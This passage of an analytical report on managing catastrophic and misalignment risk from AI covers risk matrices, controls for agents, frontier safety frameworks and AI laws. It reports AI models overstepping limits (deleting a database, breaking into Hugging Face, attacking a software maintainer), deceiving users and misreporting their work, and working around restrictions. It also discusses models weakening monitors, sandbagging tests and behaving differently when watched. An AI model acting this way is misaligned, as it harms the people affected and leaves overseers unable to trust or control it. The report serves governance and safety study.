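Scenario analysis needs no probabilities. Chin sets out step-by-step pathways for six catastrophic AI risks, including sudden and gradual loss of control. Each pathway runs from a hazard to an event to a consequence. For biological weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant knowledge, the event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. A company can go through the chain and check which of its controls would break each link. Finding a link that no control would break is useful even without an estimate of how likely the scenario is. However, a board cannot use the method to decide how much to spend or which of two scenarios to deal with first.

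Quantitative risk models add numbers to the links. Ziosi and colleagues describe one such method, which Murray and colleagues developed and researchers have applied to nine kinds of cyber risk. Analysts choose a representative attack and split it into steps. They estimate how often each step succeeds without AI, use test results to estimate how much AI changes that rate, and combine the estimates into an overall figure.

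In a simplified case, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year to extort money from small firms. One attempt in ten obtains a password, and one in five of those ends in a ransom, so 20 attacks succeed. If AI writes more convincing emails and doubles the share of attempts that obtain a password, 40 will succeed. At $500,000 in harm per successful attack, the yearly total rises from $10 million to $20 million. A critic who doubts the result can point to the step that looks wrong, and an experiment on phishing emails could settle the matter.

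This works well for cybercrime because, unlike loss of control, it has a history. Ziosi and colleagues add that loss of control may involve several interacting scenarios rather than one dominant one. A model that covers three pathways out of an unknown number gives a lower bound at best. Regulators have so far left the choice of method open. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI accepts a score, a matrix or a probability distribution, expressed in words or numbers.

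### Are invented probabilities better than ranks?

A risk manager could object that a made-up estimate of 0.5% is no more scientific than a made-up score of 1, and may do more harm because it looks like a measurement. Ziosi and colleagues share part of this worry, warning that numerical scores can compress uncertainty and give a false sense of precision.

A rank is also an invented probability. A team that chooses likelihood 1 claims that the probability is under 1% and discards any more specific estimate it had. Ranking is still subjective, too. Cox found that different users of a matrix can give opposite ratings to the same risk.

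A decision often doesn't require an exact probability. The $50 million safeguard halves the chance of the $100 billion accident, so it pays for itself, counting harm to everyone, if the yearly probability of the accident is above 0.1%. The company doesn't need to determine whether that probability is 0.5% or 3%, because both justify the safeguard. A likelihood rank of 1 is too broad for this decision, because 0.1% falls in the middle of that band.

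The sceptic's objection is stronger when experts disagree about whether the probability is above or below the break-even point. If the safeguard cost $5 billion a year, the probability would have to exceed 10% for the safeguard to be worthwhile. Some experts put it above that and others far below, so the decision depends on whom the company believes, and averaging their estimates would hide this. Setting a limit in advance and requiring the developer to show that it has met the limit would at least settle who has to produce the evidence.

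Cox recommended using matrices with caution and explaining the judgements behind them, while Krisper would abandon matrices. Cox's advice seems enough for sorting a few dozen ordinary risks, since a mistake does little harm and the company can correct it next year. Krisper's advice is better for the top severity row, where writing a 1 instead of "between 0.01% and 5%, and our experts disagree" saves little time.

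## How companies turn misalignment into ordinary controls

At the fictional insurance company, the owner of row 6, "advanced AI acts against human intent", has to choose controls for it whatever its score. Security teams have no standard control for a bad goal, but they have many for bad actions because they have spent decades limiting what employees, contractors and software can do. The owner therefore rewrites "AI pursues unintended goals" as "an agent acts without authorisation" and chooses five familiar controls: access limits, logs, human approval, incident response and a supplier questionnaire.

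Ziosi and colleagues sort measures against AI risk into four levels: the training data, the model, the system around the model and the wider ecosystem. Misalignment arises in the first two, which a company that buys its AI cannot change. Four of the five controls work on the system around the model, which the insurer can change. The fifth, the questionnaire, only gathers information about the other levels.

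### From a bad goal to an unauthorised action

In December 2025, OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software weaknesses, published *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), a list of the ten main risks for AI agents. Most start with an outsider, such as an attacker who hides instructions in a document the agent will read. The tenth, Rogue Agents, is the closest to row 6. The list describes it as "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action" and cites an incident at the software company Replit, whose coding agent deleted a customer's live database after the customer told it to change nothing.

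NIST's Generative AI Profile has no entry for misalignment, so OWASP's list, which has one for rogue agents, is an improvement. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10*, a security vendor's guide to that entry, even includes scheming, in which an agent appears to comply while pursuing a hidden aim. But the guide explains that the entry concerns how an agent behaves once it has started to go wrong, whatever the cause. Snyk's *Rogue agents*, a course for programmers, defines such agents as "malicious or compromised", which fits a hijacked agent better than one that learned the wrong goal in training.

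The cause of an incident may not matter while the company is trying to stop the agent, but it matters afterwards. If an attacker hijacked the agent, the company can delete the planted instructions and restart it. Restarting won't help if the agent's harmful goal came from training, because every copy of the model has the same goal.

The words "without authorisation" also exclude harmful actions that an agent has permission to take. Aikido, another security vendor, gives the example of a cost-cutting agent that deletes backups. Such an agent may well have permission to delete files, and deleting backups does cut costs, but nobody told it the backups were worth keeping. This is a small case of misalignment, and a control that checks only for unauthorised actions would miss it.

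### What each control leaves out

| Control | What the company keeps | What drops out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access limits | A cap on the damage an agent can do directly | Harm the agent does with permissions it needs for its job |
| Logs | A record of each action | The reason for the action |
| Human approval | A person's power to refuse | Any assurance that the person can judge the request |
| Incident response | A way to stop the agent and repair the damage | Damage that nobody can repair |
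| Supplier questionnaire | The supplier's written answers | Direct evidence about the model's goals |

Singapore's voluntary guidance for companies that deploy AI agents, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, has companies begin by deciding which tasks suit an agent and then defining its limits and permissions. The digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), presents it as the first comprehensive guide of its kind. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) gives examples of the risks it covers, including unauthorised, biased or erroneous actions, data breaches and disruption to connected systems. These go beyond unauthorised action, since an agent can be biased or mistaken while staying within its permissions, but all of them could happen within a single company during its ordinary operations.

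Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, warn that a series of individually authorised steps can lead to an outcome that nobody approved. For example, an agent that may read customer records and send email can leak the records without exceeding its permissions. Kurtz and Krawiecka recommend giving an agent access only for the task at hand and removing it afterwards, which makes such combinations of permissions rarer.

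How well human approval works depends on how much the approver can tell from the request. If one employee at the insurer has to approve 400 batches of payments in an eight-hour day, they have an average of 72 seconds for each. OWASP separately lists a related weakness, in which an agent's confident explanation persuades someone to approve a harmful action. Incident response assumes that somebody notices the problem and can undo it, but nobody could undo a permanent loss of human control.

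For the questionnaire, the insurer could use the AI Controls Matrix from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit. The matrix has 243 control objectives in 18 domains and a companion questionnaire, according to Precize's *Cloud Security Alliance’s brand-new AI Controls Matrix (AICM v1.0)*. The insurer could still learn little about row 6 from honest answers, because a supplier can truthfully report that it tests its models for deception even if it doesn't know what goals they have.

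### The Cloud Security Alliance's unfinished annex

In its April 2026 blog post *The Catastrophic Risk Annex*, the Cloud Security Alliance argues that many existing controls are inadequate for catastrophic risk because they are too abstract to validate, too static to capture how a running system behaves, and too narrow for failures that spread. The Alliance plans to extend its controls matrix with an annex on scenarios such as loss of human oversight.

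No company can meet the annex yet, because its controls are unfinished. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's project page, *Catastrophic Risk Annex*, work began in June 2026, pilot audits will take place in 2027, and the Alliance aims to finish in December 2027. In an August press release, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) still described the controls as yet to be developed. Two Alliance executives, Daniele Catteddu and John Yeoh, lead the project, and specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity and national security are writing the controls. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation that supports AI safety work, funds the project.

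The project page gives the aim as "turning existential AI concern into auditable controls". According to the April post, assessors would check that an agent cannot bypass human approval, that kill switches work under pressure and that monitoring picks up unexpected behaviour. These checks would be better than a questionnaire because an assessor would try to defeat the control instead of reading a description of it.

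The problem is that the Alliance is choosing controls by whether people can test them. An assessor can show that a kill switch stops today's agent, but nobody can run that test on a future model that anticipates the switch, which is the case that worries people about loss of control. The Alliance's planned catalogue of high-risk scenarios could matter more than the tests. If it recorded which parts of each scenario no control covers, a company using the annex would at least know about those gaps.

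### Models as insiders

Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, argues that companies should start with controls and leave models' goals for later. *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (Nadella, 2026) proposes treating advanced models as insider risks, a term security teams use for staff and contractors who could do damage with the access they already have. Nadella does not assume that the models are malicious, only that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised. "Setting aside the hard problem of alignment", he wants companies to keep controls outside the model, where it cannot tamper with them, and to assume from the start that the model is compromised. He also says an authorised person should always be able to shut it down in the middle of a task.

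Nadella also wants every meaningful action to leave evidence that people can read and models cannot alter. He insists that models show their reasoning but does not think companies can depend on it, because nobody yet knows how to make models consistently explain their reasoning faithfully. A log entry such as "paid the invoice because it was due" may therefore record the payment correctly but give the wrong reason for it.

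The comparison with employees works well for questions of authority. Neely (2026) discussed it in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, after Nadella repeated the idea at a Commonwealth Bank event in Sydney in November. A brilliant analyst does not get signing rights over the treasury account, because ability and authority are separate questions answered by different people. Organisations record the answers in a register of delegated authority, but Neely thinks most have no such register for AI.

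The comparison with employees works less well for motives. Employers rely partly on references, loyalty and the threat of dismissal, and it is unclear whether anything similar restrains a model. Unlike a dishonest employee, a flawed model can also have copies working in thousands of companies at once. Nadella addresses part of the problem by advising companies not to depend on any one model for an important outcome and not to let a model verify its own work. His advice also suits Microsoft, which sells identity and security software.

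### A bank with a purchased agent

Suppose a bank buys an AI agent to pay its suppliers' invoices and caps it at $20,000 per payment and 100 payments a day. If the caps work and are enforced outside the model, the agent cannot pay out more than $2 million a day, whatever its goal. The bank can know this without solving alignment, and it can compare the $2 million with its risk appetite, as it would for a human clerk.

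The comparison with a clerk can still mislead, because a flaw in the model would be present in every copy of the agent. A manager would not expect 50 human clerks to all go wrong on the same day, but 50 copies of the agent could, and the bank could then lose up to $100 million that day. The bank therefore needs a combined limit as well as one for each copy.

Like the insurer, the bank cannot inspect or change the model's goals. The developer decides whether to retrain the model, and a new version might have a different flaw, so the bank has to repeat its tests after each update. "An agent acts without authorisation" fairly describes the risk the bank can manage, but its controls don't correct the misalignment itself.

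### Failures that one company cannot see

Suppose 1,000 banks use AI agents, and each bank has a 1% chance of a serious failure in a year. If the failures are independent, about ten banks will have one each year, and the chance that 30 or more do so in the same year is less than one in a million. If all the agents run on one model with a shared flaw, there could be no failures in 99 years out of 100 and 1,000 in the remaining year. The average is ten a year in both cases, and every bank's risk register lists the same 1%, but a payment system could cope with ten failures much more easily than with 1,000.

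Something similar has happened with ordinary software. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers at airlines, banks and hospitals on the same day. Kurtz and Krawiecka put the cost at between $5.4 billion and $10 billion. Losing a shared model could also hit many customers at once. The Stack's *Microsoft CEO warns over concentrated AI model dependency, “hollowed out” firms* reports that in 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to cut off global access to its two flagship models.

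Some guidance recognises the problem. IMDA has a section on systemic and multi-agent risks, and OWASP's eighth entry covers failures that cascade from one automated process to the next. But such risks can be left out when one organisation adapts another's list. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, has its own AI governance framework. FINOS's reference page, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, omits the eighth entry, though FINOS may cover cascading failures elsewhere. Even a bank that had read the eighth entry would not know how many other banks used its model, although the developer or a regulator could find out.

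Responsibility is also hard to place. The invoice agent may come from a software vendor that rents the model from a developer. The developer tests the model, the vendor tests its product, and the bank tests its payment limits. All three can answer a questionnaire truthfully even if nobody has tested the combination. Singapore's guidance is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, and that the guidance also applies to third-party agents. This gives the bank a strong reason to set limits, but it also puts responsibility on the company with the least power over the model.

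Slow harms are difficult to catch even within one company, because most controls are meant to detect single events. Snyk points out that each action of a rogue agent can look reasonable while the pattern is harmful, so a rule that checks actions one at a time will miss it. The bank could also lose control gradually without any rogue agent. Each quarter it might give the agents a little more work, and some of the people who used to do that work might leave. No single decision would need to be logged as an incident. After five years, the kill switch might still pass its yearly test, but nobody could use it because the bank would no longer have enough staff to make payments without the agents.

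### The incidents of 2026

The best argument for translating misalignment into controls comes from incidents in 2026. In July, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted. In October, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most of these cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

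These were both alignment failures and ordinary security failures. Anthropic called the model's conduct in the institute's test "a severe form of dishonesty". The institute had also run the test with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. Without an outside connection, the model could not have reached the software project, whatever it was trying to do. In response to its own cases, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

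Another case was a failure of monitoring. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, where it was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026). Better logs and a faster reporting procedure would have helped, and security teams know how to set up both.

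None of these repairs required anyone to understand the models' goals. A company can cut off an internet connection in an afternoon, while alignment research may take years. If a manager had waited for an explanation of the model's motives, the connection would have stayed open in the meantime.

Still, the institute learned things from its alignment investigation that no access log would have contained. It replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked no less often, even though it often described such an attack as harmful when asked separately. This matters for products as well as tests, because customers buy many agents for their ability to use the internet.

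Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but their outputs more often stated that the model was being tested. The lower attack rate alone doesn't show whether they are better aligned or behave better when a scenario looks like a test.

### A developer whose model does the checking

Anthropic told investors that Claude already does much of the company's coding and some of its safety research. Suppose a fictional developer works the same way. Its model writes software for training the next model, and an automated monitor and a human reviewer check every change. The monitor and the reviewer each miss one harmful change in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 10 out of 1,000 harmful changes (10% of 10%) will get past both.

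But suppose the same model wrote the monitor, and the reviewer reads the model's summary of each change instead of the code. The monitor and the reviewer may then miss the same changes, so that 100 out of 1,000 get through. A misaligned model could get more through by selecting the kinds of change that both will overlook. Testing the monitor might not reveal the problem, because the model could have written the test cases too. The monitor would catch 90% of those, and the developer would record that the control worked.

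The bank is in a much better position because its payment cap holds regardless of the agent's goals, and its own accounts show whether the cap has held. At the developer, a misaligned model could weaken a control and produce the evidence that the control is sound. The developer's register would then list too low a risk score after control, and nothing else in it would show the error.

Nadella argues that no single model should control both a system's behaviour and the evidence about whether that behaviour matches the original intent. He wrote this rule for companies in general, but it fits this case. The developer could follow it by having people write the tests, though this would slow the work. It could also use an older, weaker model that its staff understand better, but a weaker model may miss what a stronger one hides. Nadella warns that using models to watch other models can create nested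 black boxes.

An easier first step would be to add a column to the register stating who or what produced the evidence for each control. If the evidence came from the model that the control is supposed to restrain, the developer has no good reason to lower the score. The same caution applies to developers' capability thresholds, because a model that recognises a test of its abilities could deliberately do badly on it.

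## Separate rules for catastrophic risk at AI developers

A frontier developer can also keep catastrophic risk out of its general risk register and write separate rules for it. Most large developers have done this in a frontier safety framework, a published policy that states which safeguards a model needs if it has certain dangerous abilities. Anthropic published the first in September 2023.

### From a named danger to a release decision

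OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, begins with three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. It sets two capability thresholds for each. A model that reaches "High" could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one that reaches "Critical" could open new routes. OpenAI's Astra model went through every stage of the framework's process in the summer of 2026.

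The company then tests the model against the thresholds. In August, early results suggested that Astra might be Critical for cyberattacks. OpenAI confirmed this on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

A model rated High needs safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development, even if the company never plans to release it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stricter isolation from the internet and automated monitoring whenever Astra uses tools. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it monitors.

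The last stage is the decision to release. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the result. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, at first to a limited set of organisations, and kept its strongest cyber abilities for trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Even the highest threshold therefore does not ban release, though it changed how OpenAI trained and released this model.

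Anthropic committed in its first policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

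Anthropic now publishes recommendations for the whole industry but says it cannot commit to following them on its own. It promises to delay only in narrow cases, for example when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. OpenAI similarly says it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this provision.

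The table compares these two policies with the third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangers | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment |
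| Thresholds | Four, each with an argument for safety that developers should be able to make | High and Critical for each danger | "Critical capability levels" for each danger |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group | Senior governance bodies, including an AGI Safety Council |

Anthropic's threshold for misalignment covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly commit sabotage "leading to irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". Read broadly, the fictional insurer's row 6 described this risk, but that meaning was lost when the risk team rewrote the row as a payment error. OpenAI's three tracked dangers do not include misalignment, although the company listed some related abilities, such as undermining safeguards,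 for further study. None of Anthropic's four thresholds covers cyberattacks, the danger for which OpenAI gave Astra its highest rating.

### Frameworks and standards compared

In October 2025, a group led from the University of Oxford compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with general risk standards. Their paper, *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), used ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894, Guide 51 and the medical device risk management standard.

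| Task | Frontier safety frameworks | Risk standards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding risks | A fixed list of dangers | A process for finding risks, but no list |
| Judging risks | Capability thresholds | Criteria based on likelihood and consequences |
| Analysing risks | Mainly tests of the model, with early signs that trigger deeper tests | Several methods, with attention to the limits of knowledge |
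| Reducing risks | Specific measures, such as filters against misuse and staged release | Reasons for each measure, a plan for carrying it out and a check on the remaining risk |
| Running the process | Named decision-makers, some outside testing and incident reporting | Separate roles for managing and overseeing risk, with enough resources |

AI developers' frameworks are much more concrete than NIST's. Meta's, for example, uses thresholds to determine whether to stop development, withhold a model, or release it. NIST calls for stopping when catastrophic risks are present but provides no comparable procedure.

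The standards are better than developers' frameworks at catching risks that nobody thought to list. OpenAI considers a risk for its framework only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Requiring a risk to be measurable is a problem for loss of control. Anthropic has told investors that its ability to measure its models' alignment may decline, and a safety policy should not stop covering a danger when the company can no longer measure it.

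OpenAI also looks at marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline. If nine companies already sell models that help an attacker, a tenth can truthfully report that its own model adds little, and so can an eleventh. Anthropic at least promises to say when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if that model's share of the industry's total risk is small.

Ziosi and colleagues want developers to combine the two approaches. In their 2026 survey of open problems, Ziosi and several of the same researchers were more critical, warning that new safety practices at frontier developers may undermine established risk management.

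### What a capability threshold leaves out

The main criticism in the Oxford comparison is that the frameworks use capability in place of risk. Their thresholds describe what a model can do, but the frameworks rarely explain how likely or severe the resulting harm would be. It is also unclear whether thresholds with the same number, such as Anthropic's older CBRN-4 for weapons and AI R&D-4 for automated research, represent equal risks.

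In a hypothetical world, 100 people want to make a biological weapon, and each has a 0.1% chance of succeeding in a given year. That is 0.1 expected successes a year, or one every ten years. Model A triples an attacker's chance and crosses the threshold, but its developer screens customers, so only ten of the attackers can use it. Model B only doubles the chance and stays below the threshold, but anyone can download it, so all 100 use it.

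| | Attackers with access | Chance for each of them | Expected successes a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither model | 0 | – | 0.10 |
| Model A, above the threshold | 10 | 0.3% | 0.12 |
| Model B, below the threshold | 100 | 0.2% | 0.20 |

Model B adds five times as much risk as model A, but only model A triggers extra safeguards. The threshold leaves out how many people can use the model and what they want to do with it.

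Developers can reasonably reply that a limit on risk would rest on guesses, because nobody knows how many such attackers exist or how often they would succeed. But a company can test today whether a model gives useful help with a weapon. A threshold for that capability also lets the company decide how to respond before a finished model and a launch date make delay expensive.

Capability thresholds work best for weapons and cyberattacks, where testers can set a task and see whether the model completes it. Automated research has been harder to assess. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the threshold then in force for such research, but said that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and needed assessments "more subjective than we would like".

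Anthropic has since changed the definition more than once. Models now cross the threshold if they could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly involve automated research. In July the company clarified that the second test measures the total rate of progress. If AI did much of the work but progress from other sources slowed enough to keep the total level, the models would not cross the threshold. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement. However, a company whose total progress stayed level in this way would already depend heavily on AI to build and check its next models, which is when misalignment is hardest to detect.

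### The laws that single out catastrophe

The frameworks began as voluntary promises, and legislators then built on them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act sets duties for providers of the most capable models, and one way to meet them is to follow the safety and security chapter of a voluntary code of practice. Meta declined to sign the code, but the Act still applies to the company.

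| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | EU code, safety chapter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same | Presumed to be covered above 10²⁵ operations |
| Developers with the fullest duties | Yearly revenue above $500 million | The same | Any provider of such a model |
| Size of harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | The same | No figure; large effects on health, safety, security, rights or society that can spread at scale |
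| Causes | Help with weapons of mass destruction, unsupervised cyberattacks or serious crimes, a model evading control | The same | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

New York's legislature originally set the threshold for catastrophic harm at 100 deaths or serious injuries. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the bill close to California's law. The state has already opened registration for developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

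All three include loss of control in a legal or official text, which NIST avoided doing in its framework and its Generative AI Profile. California also requires developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risk from models they use internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

The definition in SB 53 has the same weakness as the top row of a risk matrix, because an accident that kills 51 people and one that kills everyone are both "catastrophic". Companies' own definitions start much higher. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and Anthropic's policy mentions existential threats and "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Both companies therefore keep separate documents for the law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, addresses California and EU requirements, and Blockport's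 *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that it uses the lower figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion. An explosion that killed 60 people could therefore be a catastrophe under this framework but fall short of severe harm under the Preparedness Framework.

California's law mainly requires disclosure. A large developer must describe how it sets thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and decides on release, but it chooses the thresholds itself. It breaks the law if it ignores its own framework or makes misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company subject to all of the law's requirements. The EU code is stricter because a signatory must decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable and may proceed only if it judges that the model is within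 that level.

The laws also point developers back to the general standards. The first item a developer must cover under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act is how it incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 are obvious candidates for the first two, and a developer would naturally look to its competitors' frameworks for best practices. In Europe, official standards are due to replace the code, and a provider that follows them will be presumed to comply with the parts of the Act they cover.

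Applying ISO/IEC 42001 or the NIST framework could improve AI developers' own frameworks where they are weak, for instance by making developers explain their criteria and check what risk remains. But both leave it to the developer to set a limit on catastrophic risk.

### How outsiders rate the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from older safety-critical industries. The criteria cover finding, analysing and reducing risks, and governing the whole process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%, so the low scores only partly reflect some companies lagging behind others.

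Almost every company failed to set numerical limits on risk, look systematically for unknown risks, or specify the capability at which it would pause development. The last gap is surprising because *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, lists commitments to halt development among the features that such policies share. Many companies have apparently promised to halt development without specifying what capability would lead them to do so.

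The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, grades companies more broadly. Its AI Safety Index covers safety frameworks, risk assessment, current harms, governance, information sharing and plans for existential safety. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and five other companies a D or D−. No company scored above a D on existential safety.

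Both ratings predate Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026 and the changes OpenAI made that summer. The 65 criteria also favour the methods of older industries, so a framework built on capability thresholds loses marks for lacking numbers that nobody yet knows how to produce. A grade for a document is weak evidence of how a company behaves, since it could write an excellent policy and ignore it, or do careful work without publishing it.

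### The release that OpenAI cancelled

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which is some evidence of how AI developers act in practice. According to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* in The Wall Street Journal (Zeff, 2026), the company had planned an October launch, and the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help.

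Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave two reasons. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor, in that it did not always tell users honestly what it had or had not done. It was also worse at staying within its instructions, continuing tasks without asking permission and sometimes using outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

These are alignment failures, and OpenAI stopped a release because tests found them. Row 6 at the insurer could never have led to that decision, since its score was within the company's risk appetite. OpenAI sacrificed a more capable product weeks before its debut, which is better evidence of commitment than anything in a published policy.

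The case is weaker evidence for frontier safety frameworks themselves. Jain's reasons were about the model's behavior, while the Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for capabilities. OpenAI had said in August that it needed an approach that went beyond that framework. It had not published what level of deception would block a release, so outsiders cannot tell whether it set that level before or after seeing the results.

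An ordinary product-quality review might also have stopped this model without considering catastrophic risk, because customers don't want an agent that misreports its work and exceeds its instructions. A harder test of the catastrophic-risk rules would be a model that customers loved and that failed only because it endangered outsiders.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released earlier the same month, came somewhat closer to that. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model was OpenAI's most aligned to date by the company's own tests, but that its written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Releasing it anyway may have been a reasonable trade, but good alignment results are less reassuring when the people checking them can see less of how the model reached its answers.

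Cancelling a release does not remove the dangers of training and internal testing. During a test in July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. In response, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

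On the day OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run of this kind. The pause in releases was short, though, as GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026).

### Separate or integrated?

The best reason for a separate process is that it doesn't obscure how large the harm could be. Nobody has to score a global catastrophe from 1 to 5, or describe it in the terms used for a copyright claim. Specialists run the tests, and a result above the threshold calls for a response however unlikely anyone thinks a catastrophe is.

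A separate process can lose the funding and systems that a large company already has for managing its other risks. Risk standards stress that a company must give risk management enough resources, but Ziosi and colleagues found that most frameworks are vague about this or do not address it. OpenAI's monitoring shows that a developer can spend heavily when it is worried. But a small specialist team is also easy to reorganise. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, while OpenAI says the team still exists.

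Access to the board is another weak point. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report before sharing it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the directors. The directors therefore learn of the decision after the executives have made it, except when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models are dangerous anyway. The board and the trust must then approve the report themselves, which is sensible because that argument is the most open to abuse.

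Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a Risk Report when its models have crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits important information. The trust can also ask for a review at any time. About once a year, another outside review checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether the results were safe. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, and developers have promised to use outside auditors under a White House accord.

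A company that writes its own rules can also change them. In May 2025, eight days before it first applied one of its security standards to a model, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the threats that standard had to withstand. It explained that the dangers in question did not depend much on a few employees stealing the model, which may well be correct. But an independent checker would have been useful then, to confirm that Anthropic made the change for this reason and not to meet the deadline.

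Jonas Schuett, who had asked NIST to recommend internal audits, proposed borrowing the missing parts from ordinary corporate governance. In *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks From AI* (2022), he applied a model that banks and other large companies already use. At an AI developer it would work roughly as follows:

- Research and product teams own the risks they create and run the controls.
- Risk and compliance specialists advise those teams, set methods and challenge their assessments.
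- Internal auditors check both groups and report to the board instead of to management.

The risk management model is meant to close gaps between teams, and the Hugging Face incident shows how such a gap can matter. Whether the AI model could escape depended on its abilities, which safety researchers assess, and on the strength of its test environment, which security engineers handle. An auditor who looked at both could have asked why nobody was monitoring an AI model with those abilities in that environment.

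In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024), Schuett argued that internal auditors could find risk practices that do not work, give directors a more accurate picture of the danger, and receive reports from whistleblowers. He also warned that audits slow people down, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that audits only help if the auditors can recognise bad practices. The last problem is serious at a frontier developer, because few people understand the tests well enough to challenge them and most of those who do already work for the developers.

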